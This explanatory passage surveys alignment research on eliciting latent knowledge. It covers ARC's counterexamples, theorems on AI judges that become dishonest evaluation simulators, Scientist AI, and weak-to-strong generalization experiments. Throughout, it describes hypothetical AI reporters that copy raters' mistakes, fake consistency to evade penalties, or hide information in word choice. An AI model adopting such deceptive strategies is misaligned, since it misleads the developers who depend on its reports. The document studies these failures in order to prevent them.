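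A reporter under a time penalty benefits from any argument that lets it stop early. An honest reporter would answer "yes, the diamond is there" only after finding an argument that the diamond will stay. A faster reporter would stop as soon as it found an argument that *either* the diamond will stay *or* the viewer will believe it stayed. This looser condition never produces a wrong answer in training, so the penalty favors it if it ever saves time there. Suppose, for illustration, that looking for such an argument takes 1,000 steps and finishing the prediction takes a million. The search saves time on average if it succeeds more than once in every 1,000 attempts.

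A judge evaluating the tidy download function may likewise be able to predict approval once it has established that the function is short and passes its tests, before it has considered the names of neighboring folders. A penalty for late computation would reward the judge for stopping once it can predict the rater's verdict.

### Details of the judge and consistent answers

A direct translator works like a dictionary for one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, a test that would produce gibberish with a predictor whose variables meant something else. A human simulator would work with any predictor that represented the video the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors with which it gives plausible answers. They justify this in terms of description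 length. If we know how a person sees the world, we can also learn a lot about the predictor from a good dictionary, so the same bits help describe both.

A simulator can avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to. It examines a few randomly chosen details of the predictor, answers as a person would if they match, and gives nonsense if they don't, so it works with only one predictor. The check takes little time, but the simulator needs extra storage for what the predictor should look like.

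That penalty would be large for a predictor with a long description, but even a very large model can have a short description. In the Game of Life, for example, three rules govern any number of cells. Christiano and colleagues point out, however, that a useful predictor must also describe the world's starting conditions, which include people. They doubt that this would make the penalty effective, though they don't regard the question as completely settled.

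The last penalty compares a reporter's answers to many different inputs. If two scenes involve almost the same actions but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene is probably a human simulator.

Correlations between answers can provide a subtler clue. In one example, the SmartVault repeatedly accesses a memory location, which can corrupt the camera. The predictor accounts for this and gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defense against the robber a 1% chance. A person who sees the memory access but doesn't understand its importance gives each a 1% chance. The predictor forecasts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. The simulator treats tampering and a successful defense as equally good explanations for those videos, so it gives each a probability of 25% across all the scenes. It almost never reports both together,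 although unrelated events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, without this negative correlation. Developers could penalize the correlation without knowing whether tampering occurred in any particular scene.

A dishonest reporter could respond by adjusting its answers to add an opposite correlation. To know which way to adjust, it has to find out where a person's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor on many scenes would take a lot of computation, but the reporter might find the same errors with a medium-sized model. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the medium-sized model is only twice the size of the human's, while the full predictor is a trillion times the size of the human's. They also suspect that there is always some way to fake consistency, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough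 to establish the truth. But they call this argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some check would give translation a large computational advantage.

### The 2022 prize proposals

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for methods that could survive these counterexamples. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honorable mentions. The center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") groups most of the submissions by the counterexamples that defeat them.

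A simulator must give the same answers whenever two scenes produce the same video, so several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

A reporter can vary its answers without becoming more honest. It works out which situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, then picks one and answers as if it were true. To pick, it uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed, a number that determines a random choice. In training scenes where people are sure what happened, they consider only one situation possible, so the random choice causes no errors. In other scenes, the answers depend on the internal state but don't indicate whether the diamond is there. A code judge of this kind might give different scores to two functions that look equally safe, regardless of how secure they actually are.

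Other entrants wanted to reward *useful* variation in the reporter's answers. They proposed training a second AI system on those answers and rewarding the reporter when they helped that system, for instance by letting it guess the predictor's internal state. A reporter could earn this reward by encoding the useful information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to versions that blocked these simple codes. Defeating those versions required the stronger assumption that the reporter could efficiently encode information in its choice among the situations a person would find possible.

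Another prizewinning idea is for developers to train a series of gradually stronger predictors and adapt the reporter from one to the next. For a simple predictor, translation may be the easiest option. If each new predictor differs only slightly from the last, updating the translator might always be easier than switching to a simulator. The Alignment Research Center relates this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that systems trained to be honest early on will stay honest because they need only small updates.

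A problem arises when a predictor acquires a completely new way of making predictions. Even if the predictor gives the new method little weight at first, the translator would need a new dictionary to cover it, and adding a simulator for that part could be easier. The resulting system could report honestly on knowledge stored in the old form and simulate a person for the rest. If a code judge developed this way, testing it on familiar kinds of flaws would provide little evidence about how it reports flaws that it detects by a new method.

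### Routing the judge's thinking through a human model

A different approach would make honest translation useful for the predictor's own task. *ELK Proposal* describes a system in which the predictor does part of its reasoning through a simulated person. Partway through a prediction, an encoder translates the predictor's current knowledge into the simulated person's terms. The simulated person reasons from there, and a decoder passes the result back to the predictor. At the end, the encoder translates the predictor's conclusions too, and a reporter reads the answer from the simulated person's beliefs.

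The simulated person should contribute more to the prediction if the encoder gives it accurate information. An encoder that only worked out what a person would conclude from the video would waste part of the time available. The encoder might still translate accurately during the prediction, then switch to simulation when producing a report. To prevent this, developers could randomize the time of the handover so that the encoder couldn't distinguish helping with a prediction from producing a report.

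*ELK Proposal* credits the researcher Evan Hubinger with a counterexample that it accepts as decisive. The encoder could compute what extra cameras *would* show if someone installed them, and pass on those views. In training, they would give the simulated person an accurate picture of the room and help with prediction as much as a translation would. A more sophisticated attack could fool those cameras too. The encoder would then report exactly what they would show, and the simulated person would believe the diamond was safe even though the predictor had already worked out that it was gone.

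The simulated person could also do useful work without learning anything true. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a predictor that needs the result of a calculation. The reporter could describe an imaginary room with a computer in the corner doing the calculation, and say that everything that happens next depends on the output. The simulated person would then work out the result, but their picture of the room would have almost no connection to the real one. *ELK Proposal* estimates a 90% chance that every simple design fails on at least one counterexample.

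### Why translation may stay cheaper

The direct translator can save computation by reusing the judge's own reasoning about a response, while a simulator has to start again from what the rater sees. Christiano and colleagues think this advantage may grow with the size of the judge and could last, provided that human-style inference stays hard enough.

Simulating raters takes even more computation when they are careful. Suppose a reviewer spends three hours tracing a program and correctly concludes that it can write past the end of an array. A simulator could predict that conclusion by reproducing the three hours of reasoning, or by checking whether the judge already represents the error, as a direct translator does. Wherever raters are usually right, a limit on computation would favor the check. Training would still reward the judge for matching mistakes it can learn to predict, so it might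 produce a judge that is mostly honest but repeats those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues would welcome even a reporter that used direct translation as only one of several internal steps, because developers might then be able to extract that step and use it alone.

Better-informed raters would also take more work to simulate. The Alignment Research Center's counterexamples involve a simulator of people who have extensive AI assistance. The Center grants that such a simulator could be too slow or complex to have an advantage, or might even answer every question correctly, but says that showing this would take a new argument.

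Translation may also be short for judges built on language models, which might represent "secure" much as reviewers use the word. In the simplest case, a single neuron would track the concept, and the translator would only have to read that neuron. Christiano and colleagues think it possible that language models work mostly with human concepts, but also that some of the models' reasoning is alien to people and will become more so as the models surpass human abilities. In experiments where a weaker model stands in for the rater, larger models have copied fewer of its errors, which doesn't fit a simple rule that more capable models simulate more.

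The counterexamples concern the worst case, because Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They fear that a method could work on current systems and then fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to replace it. For practical use, they suggest training many different reporters and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. They find it plausible that this would handle ontology mismatches in practice, but expect it to break down for large models that do their own learning or planning internally.

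Christiano, writing with colleagues, gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method could solve the problem in the worst case, meaning that it would work whatever kind of model training produced. He put the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Even if no worst-case method exists, ordinary training could still produce a direct translator in a particular judge.

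## What has been proved about training on an evaluator's feedback

Christiano and colleagues argued from imagined cases, so the strength of each argument depends on how plausible its case is. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues stated the problem mathematically and proved what an evaluator's feedback can and can't guarantee. Their results apply to any trained system that answers questions, including a judge that labels code as correct or incorrect, although they call the system an "agent".

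### The judge and its evaluator in one diagram

A causal influence diagram is a network of variables connected by arrows. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables describe what the agent does, and a utility variable holds the reward that training tries to increase. An arrow into a chance variable stands for direct influence, while an arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides. One way to draw the paper's code example, in which an engineer labels the code that the agent has to judge, uses five variables:

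| Symbol | Kind of variable | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ | Chance | The code |
| $Y$ | Chance | Whether the code is correct |
| $D$ | Decision | The agent's label |
| $E$ | Chance | The engineer's label |
| $U$ | Utility | 1 if $D = E$, otherwise 0 |

Arrows run from $X$ to $D$ and $E$ because the agent and the engineer both read the code. Arrows also run from $D$ and $E$ to $U$ because the reward depends on whether the agent's and engineer's labels match. If the engineer can also find out whether the code works, another arrow runs from $Y$ to $E$. When the code has failures too subtle for the engineer to detect, that arrow is missing and the engineer has to guess.

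In a diagram, a variable is observable for a decision if an arrow leads directly from it to that decision, and latent otherwise. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It became observable for Johann Galle when he found it with a telescope in 1846, so a diagram would then have an arrow from Neptune to his decision. In "eliciting latent knowledge", "latent" means latent for the person asking the question.

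The world may also change after training. Friedl and colleagues represent a change, such as a move from ordinary code to code written to fool reviewers, as an intervention $\sigma$ that replaces some of the diagram's probabilities. Developers can train on a set $\mathcal{S}$ of the resulting distributions, usually much smaller than the set of all possible ones. An agent is robustly capable if it chooses an optimal policy under every distribution. For example, suppose a weather agent earns reward for correct answers and learns that its wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If it is robustly capable, it stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from its other measurements.

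Let $\mathcal{M}^*$ be the true diagram and $\mathcal{M}^A$ the agent's own model of the world. If the agent observes $o$, its answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest, in the sense defined earlier, when

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o) \ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible answer } \hat{y}.$$

The answer is truthful when $Y = y$. An evaluation simulator gives the value the evaluator considers most likely instead.

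### When honest answers are true

An honest agent can be wrong because it lacks information or because it has a poor model of the world. The paper gives the example of an honest football referee who relies on linesmen to call offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, even an excellent referee will repeat their occasional mistakes. Another honest referee has perfect linesmen but believes they have been bribed, so he ignores a correct report and makes the wrong call.

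The first result, Theorem 4.1, rules out both problems. It assumes that the agent's observations settle the question, so that for each possible $o$ there is one value $y^*$ with $\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^*}(Y = y^* \mid o) = 1$. In almost all environments that meet some further conditions, there is then a capability threshold above which

$$\arg\max_y \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o) = y^*.$$

Here $\arg\max$ means the most probable value of $y$. The agent's best guess is always right, so its answers are honest exactly when they are truthful.

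The proof builds on a theorem by Richens and Everitt, who also co-wrote this paper. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) showed that an agent that does well under enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The 2024 proof recovers the model by finding the changes at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose an agent must judge whether an unseen program works, and an experimenter swaps in a working program with probability $q$. An agent that knows $q$ should switch from "broken" to "works" when the total chance of a working program passes one half. If it switches at $q = 0.375$, it must be giving ordinary programs a 20% chance of working, since $0.375 + 0.625 \times 0.2 = 0.5$.

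Regret is the expected reward an agent gives up compared with an optimal policy. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every mixture of such changes, then for small $\delta$ the errors in its model are at most proportional to $\delta$. The model therefore gives the true answer a probability of at least $1 - K\delta$, and any other answer at most $K\delta$, where $K$ is a constant that depends on the environment. When $\delta$ is below $1/(2K)$, the true answer is the most probable.

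Rewarding true answers would therefore make honesty the best policy for such an agent. The same is true for less capable agents, because an agent that earns 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer it considers most likely. Problems arise when the developers can't tell which answers are true.

### Labels with learnable mistakes

Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistakes learnable if, for some training distribution and some observation $o$,

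$$\arg\max_y \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^*}(E = y \mid o) \ \neq\ \arg\max_y \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^*}(Y = y \mid o).$$

The left side is the label the evaluator will most likely give, and the right side is the most likely truth. The tidy download function fits this definition if its check on the start of the path makes "insecure" the most likely truth but "secure" the most likely label. By Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. The agent earns reward for matching $E$, so its optimal answer for the download function is "secure", although an accurate model of the world implies "insecure".

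This definition has a threshold that a preference model's loss lacks. If raters miss a recognizable flaw 40% of the time, answering "insecure" earns an average reward of 0.6 and answering "secure" earns 0.4, so the honest answer is still optimal. The best answer changes only when raters miss the flaw more than half the time. But a preference model's ideal score changes with the exact proportion of raters who choose each option, as in the earlier example where only 60% chose the secure function. Mistakes too rare to count as learnable under the theorem can therefore still distort a preference model's scores.

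The theorem's claim that the agent simulates the evaluator follows almost directly from the reward, since an agent rewarded for matching the evaluator must match it to be optimal. To show that the agent is also dishonest, the proof must establish that it believes something other than what it reports. This step relies on the result about world models, which requires the agent to behave near-optimally under a much wider range of changes than training normally includes.

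Richens and Everitt's theorem has another limit for code, because its exact version covers only variables that influence the reward. Sunshine influences the measurements in a weather report, so it can affect a reward based on them. But a program's correctness follows from its text. If the engineer labels programs only by reading them, correctness doesn't influence the label or the reward, so the theorem does not imply that the agent represents it. The agent could then predict the engineer's label without noticing the flaw, like the judge in the earlier example. If the engineer ran the code, correctness would affect the test results, and the test results would affect the label.

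### Labels that are right throughout training

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes on any training distribution but makes some on at least one distribution outside training. This describes almost any human evaluator. A training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them. Under the theorem's assumption, such a strategy may produce an evaluation simulator.

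The proof compares a reward for giving the most likely value of $Y$ with a reward for matching $E$. The evaluator's labels are correct on every distribution in $\mathcal{S}$, so the same policies are optimal for both rewards there. An agent that is optimal at matching $E$ under every distribution is therefore also optimal under the first reward throughout training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. When that agent is later given code that fools the engineer, it gives the engineer's wrong answer.

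This is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. The agent still reads code well, but it uses that skill to predict the engineer's label.

The theorem shows that a strategy may fail to produce an honest agent, but it gives no probability of failure. A strategy that produced an honest agent in 999 runs out of 1,000 would still meet its description. The theorem also relies heavily on the assumption that the strategy is indifferent, while the paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues count the training algorithm, and so its inductive bias, as part of the strategy, which means that a strategy known to favor the direct translator would not be indifferent. The theorem doesn't settle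 whether gradient descent, or any particular penalty on the simulator, favors honesty.

### From ideal agents to a real judge

No real judge is optimal under every distribution. Theorem 5.1 requires the agent to be optimal only where the evaluator errs, but even that is demanding. Suppose the evaluator makes fully predictable mistakes on 1% of the training questions and none on the rest. A judge that always tells the truth gets 99% of the available reward, so its regret is 0.01. Any judge with a lower regret must sometimes repeat the evaluator's mistakes. A judge with a regret of 0.03 might always be honest but misjudge some difficult code.

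A judge trained on finite data can also fail to learn a pattern that is learnable in the paper's sense. The paper defines learnability using the true probabilities, so a mistake that appears three times in a million labels still counts as learnable. The theorem does not establish how many examples a model needs before it copies such a mistake, but experiments with a weaker model as the rater address this question directly.

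Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This removes the ontology mismatch on which Christiano and colleagues based their main argument. The assumption makes the negative results more worrying, since they hold even when the developers and the agent agree on what "secure" means, and Theorem 4.1 less reassuring, since it is proved only for that case. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if the question referred to nothing in the agent's model.

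The evaluator in the paper's formula has a correct model of the world and makes the best possible use of it, which the authors call too optimistic. Such an evaluator would reach the same conclusion as the judge if both saw the same code, so it could make a predictable mistake only if it saw less. Taken literally, the formula therefore excludes the most common problem for a judge, which is that real raters may see all the code and still miss the flaw. But the proof of Theorem 5.1 only needs a reward for matching the evaluator, and an evaluator that reasoned less well would make more mistakes for the judge to match.

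Another condition is that the agent's answer must not affect the part of the world that determines its reward. A judge learning from a fixed set of labels meets this condition, because its score can't change which function a rater already chose. The condition fails when developers train the judge and the optimizer together, because the judge's scores then shape the outputs it sees next. Friedl and colleagues note that Ceriscioli and Mohan have partly extended the world-model theorem to cases where decisions affect the environment.

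Feedback could also depend on more than behavior, for example on what interpretability tools find inside the judge. The paper suggests this for future work, and its theorems neither rule it out nor show that it would work. The random-choice counterexample from the Alignment Research Center already defeats some rewards that use a model's internal state.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) makes a separate impossibility claim about supervisors who see only a model's text. It proposes also giving them signals that the model can't independently control under standard training, such as its uncertainty about each word it produces. These signals might expose a model that is making up an answer. It is less clear that they would expose a human simulator, which could show little uncertainty about the word "secure" because it is confident that the rater expects it.

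### Why proper scoring rules do not solve the problem

Economists and statisticians have long known how to reward honest forecasts. A strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the highest expected score only for reporting the probability they actually believe. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who reports probability $q$ scores $\ln q$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't. If they believe the probability is $p$, their expected score is

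$$p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

which is highest at $q = p$.

But to calculate the score, someone has to know whether the event happened. Suppose a judge gives a function a 5% chance of being secure but expects the reviewer to call it secure with 90% probability. If the developers could score the judge against the truth, it would expect to score best by reporting 5%. If they use the reviewer's label instead, reporting 5% has an expected score of −2.70, compared with −0.33 for reporting 90%. The rule then rewards the judge for honestly forecasting the reviewer's label. A preference model's pairwise loss is the same rule, with the sign reversed, applied to the rater's choice.

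Friedl and colleagues argue that rules of this kind also fall short because a judge in use usually gets no reward for an honest answer. In a Vickrey auction, by contrast, the highest bidder wins the object but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the object is worth to you. That incentive depends on the winner actually receiving the object. A judge's training must produce honesty that persists without a reward, and even a perfect scoring rule during training would not settle how the judge generalizes.

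Scoring rules are designed to elicit a probability, but the paper seeks a plain answer, and it cites a proof by Heinrich that no scoring rule can elicit the most probable value in general. This matters less when a question has a fixed list of possible answers, because a reward of 1 for the true answer and 0 for any other makes the most probable answer the best one to give. But someone must still know the true answer to assign that reward.

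### Scientist AI

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the theorems, but one research program would change the training setup they describe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would predict and explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. The paper makes its case without equations. Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that training a system to be honest only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data.

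*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea formally. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both this paper and the impossibility paper. According to the impossibility paper, its results also apply to systems like Scientist AI.

The proposal separates facts from claims. If a reviewer writes that a function is secure, the training data record only that the reviewer wrote this, with the source and date, and not that it is true. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that could explain the record, and these must include "the function is secure". The predictor assigns this statement a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the statement helps explain the data. Developers can later ask the predictor whether the function is secure, or separately what a reviewer would say about it.

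Under this scheme, the predictor can learn that reviewers overlook neighboring folder names and use this to explain why they mistakenly approved. It gets no reward for repeating their mistake when asked about security, so the incentive behind Theorem 5.1 is absent. The training objective must also have a unique minimum, at the Bayesian posterior (the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and all the data). Such an objective would not score honest answers and simulated ones equally.

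It is difficult to make "the function is secure" mean what the developers intend. For most code, nobody has recorded whether it is secure, so the predictor learns about this statement indirectly. It might take the statement to mean "a careful reviewer would find the function secure", which could explain the reviews just as well. Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong meaning would be hard to maintain, because it would have to fit measurements, contradictions, translations and claims from many sources. They expect the intended meaning to give the most compact explanation.

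This is another argument from simplicity, and like the earlier ones it could fail where people share the same blind spot. The paper presents it as an assumption that developers should test, for instance by comparing the system's answers to factual questions with its answers about what people would claim. The paper specifies requirements for the data processing but gives no finished algorithm. The proposal avoids the theorems' conclusions only if its assumptions about meaning hold.

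Their main safety theorem concerns a different kind of failure. It limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ measures how much training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, or very large ones, and training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. The theorem does not cover isolated honest mistakes, so it does not guarantee that a judge would report the flaw in one download function.

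This approach does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, as its proponents acknowledge, because the predictor may contain knowledge that it can't express in words. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that the system may withhold knowledge but argues that people could trust it when it expresses high confidence. A judge built this way might give the tidy function a 50% chance of being secure even though the judge's hidden layers represented the flaw. That estimate would at least warn a developer to look more closely, which a human simulator's confident approval would not.

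Most of today's judges start from pretrained language models, but Scientist AI would not. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could still train an existing language model with the new objective and data format and check whether its reasoning becomes safer and more accurate.

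## Experiments in which a weaker model stands in for the rater

The theorem on learnable mistakes doesn't establish how many labels a judge must be trained on before it copies its raters. This is hard to test with people, because nobody has reliable answers for the tasks that people judge badly. In December 2023, researchers at OpenAI replaced the rater with a small language model and the judge with a much larger one. They chose tasks with known correct answers and trained the larger model only on the smaller model's labels.

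### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran each experiment in three steps. First, they trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for part of a dataset and had it label the rest. Second, they trained a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Third, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. That copy's accuracy, called the ceiling, is an estimate of how well the student could do if it used its full ability.

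The supervisor stands in for the rater, and the student for the judge. A direct translator could answer correctly where the supervisor was wrong, while a simulator would repeat the supervisor's mistakes. The language models all belonged to the GPT-4 family and had not been trained as assistants. GPT-4, the largest, took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student closes:

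$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{supervisor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{supervisor}}}.$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no more accurate than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it matches the ceiling. In a side experiment on recognizing photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with an accuracy of 56.6%. A stronger vision model reached 74.9% after training on correct labels and 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels, so its PGR was

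$$\frac{64.2 - 56.6}{74.9 - 56.6} = \frac{7.6}{18.3} = 0.42.$$

Another vision model had a higher PGR (0.58) but an accuracy of only 60.7%, because its ceiling was 63.7%. PGR should therefore be read alongside accuracy.

### Results on language, chess and human preferences

In almost every combination of models, the student became more accurate than its supervisor. How much more depended on the task.

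| Task | Correct label | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | The dataset's answer | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models are close in size | Falls |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | The human rater's choice | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Rises little, if at all |

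The language datasets covered subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, and the researchers turned each one into a choice between two answers. On chess, fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some students worse than they were without any fine-tuning.

Reward modeling is the task closest to an AI judge's work. The student learned from the small model's estimates of which response people would prefer. The "correct" labels were the choices of OpenAI's human raters, so PGR on this task measures how well the student learned to predict their approval. Even so, the student recovered little of the gap. Burns and colleagues leave open why the language and reward-modeling results differ, and they conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for models that surpass people.

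Two changes helped on some tasks. The researchers first trained the student to generate the conversations in the preference data, ignoring which response people had chosen. This raised PGR on reward modeling by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. They also trained a chain of gradually larger models, each on labels from the one before, similar to the prizewinning proposal to adapt a reporter from one predictor to the next. The chain clearly improved results on chess, especially for the largest students, but helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

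### How students pick up the supervisor's mistakes

When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on reward modeling often rose at first, then fell well before training had used every example once. Because no example had been repeated, the fall could not be ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples it sees many times. The student was apparently learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model might learn to answer honestly first and to copy errors later.

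Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and 15 on the language datasets, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels gained only about 5 of the 15 points on the language datasets.

Student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two models give the same answer, measures copying more directly. With ordinary training, it was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and a student agrees with it on 80%, the student must share the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 10% of questions, which is a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Some of these shared mistakes may come from questions that would mislead either model, rather than from copying.

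Training on weak labels also made the correct answer easier to read from the student's internal state, even though the student's outputs repeated some of the labels' errors. This was measured on a subset of the language datasets with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy before the student was fine-tuned on weak labels and 78% afterward. The fine-tuned students' own answers were clearly less accurate than those probes.

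To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own answers. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the student gives to one of the two answers to question $x$, $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's probability for it, and $\hat f(x)$ the student's probability rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big),$$

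where CE is cross-entropy, a logarithmic loss like the one used for preference models, and $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own answer counts. This is the same as training the student toward the mixture $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f(x)$.

Suppose the supervisor gives a function an 80% chance of being secure and the student gives it 30%, which rounds to 0. Ordinary training pulls the student up toward 80%. For the largest students, $\alpha$, the weight on the student's own rounded prediction, rises to 0.75, so the target becomes $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.2$. Training then pulls the student down toward 20%, making it more confident that the supervisor is wrong. The researchers increased $\alpha$ gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, during which the student learns the task mainly from the supervisor's labels.

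With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly by making the student agree less with the supervisor's errors. Smaller students did slightly worse with it. The method depends on the student's own answers being reliable. If a judge already answered by predicting what a rater would say, the confidence loss would strengthen those predictions too.

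### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students consistently agreed less with a given supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although training rewarded them all for agreeing. The opposite would be expected if more capable judges found simulation easier. The trend also held when the researchers measured cross-entropy instead of counting matching answers. On chess and reward modeling, where they did not stop training early, overall agreement also fell as student size increased.

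On a question with two possible answers, a student that rejects its supervisor's wrong answer must be right. In chess, a student can reject the supervisor's bad move and still choose another bad one. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors on chess but also recovered a smaller share of the performance gap, so lower agreement alone is weak evidence that a model is using what it knows.

Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. Earlier research on distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, found that the learning model often fails to match the other even when it has enough capacity. If Burns and colleagues are right, the supervisor's errors were so hard to predict that they acted much like the random errors in the earlier loss calculation, which favor neither honesty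 nor simulation.

### Tests with mistakes that are easy to predict

Burns and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling how predictable the mistakes were. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions, to serve as supervisors and students. Each supervisor could use only some of the features, while its student could use them all and so could in principle reproduce every answer the supervisor gave. The students were barely more accurate than their supervisors, and their answers matched the supervisors' answers far more often than the supervisors were right.

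The researchers then made labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct ones at random. Students trained on those labels became much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the labels contained both a supervisor's predictable mistakes and random flips. The students were about as accurate as the supervisor without the flips. They had filtered out the random errors and kept the predictable ones, as expected from the loss calculation.

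Fully fine-tuned language models showed a similar pattern. When the researchers put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a weak model's natural mistakes. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

The most extreme test added a sentence after each question saying whether the supervisor thought the proposed answer was correct, so the student could fit every label by repeating that verdict. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, which still helped on several datasets. The students' resistance to copying had depended on how hard the supervisor was to predict.

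### When the rater is a person

Burns and colleagues don't think their results refute the human simulator argument. They write that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Their students were trained on far less data, and the reward models, for instance, went through theirs only once. A company that keeps collecting preferences and retraining its judge could get closer to the point where the judge can learn even subtle rater mistakes.

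The researchers also warn about a problem they call imitation saliency. Future models will probably have prominent internal representations of human behavior, while the student models in these experiments may have had no features suited to imitating a weak model. Pretraining on human writing gives a language model little reason to learn which questions a small GPT-4-style model gets wrong. Christiano's argument about reusing knowledge of the rater therefore hardly applies to these experiments, though it applies directly to a judge trained on human labels. The test that puts the weak model's verdict in the prompt makes imitation too easy, because a real judge has to work out what the rater would say.

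The experiments may also have made correct answers unusually easy to learn. The students' pretraining data probably contained good human answers to similar science and common-sense questions. This objection applies less to the vision experiment, whose students had learned from images without labels and still did better than AlexNet.

The scaling result is evidence against the simple claim that greater capability always makes a judge copy its rater more. It is weaker evidence about Christiano and colleagues' worst case, because sentiment and common sense are already human concepts and may need hardly any translation.

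### Which mistakes a student inherits

Later theoretical work has tried to explain why students don't copy all of their teachers' errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups most of the explanations by the advantage they attribute to the student: greater capacity, stronger or differently structured regularization (constraints that discourage a model from fitting every detail), or stopping training before it absorbs the teacher's errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for simple models that a student can compensate for a teacher with too little regularization. They also showed that a student can learn easy features from the teacher while its own pretraining supplies harder ones that the teacher can't capture. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) argues that much of the earlier theory is abstract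 and doesn't guarantee that practical, gradient-based training will produce these gains.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for linear students trained with squared error. In the simplest version, the supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can represent, $e_{\text{in}}$, and a part that it can't, $e_{\text{out}}$. The average squared errors are then

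$$\text{supervisor: } \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student: } A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2,$$

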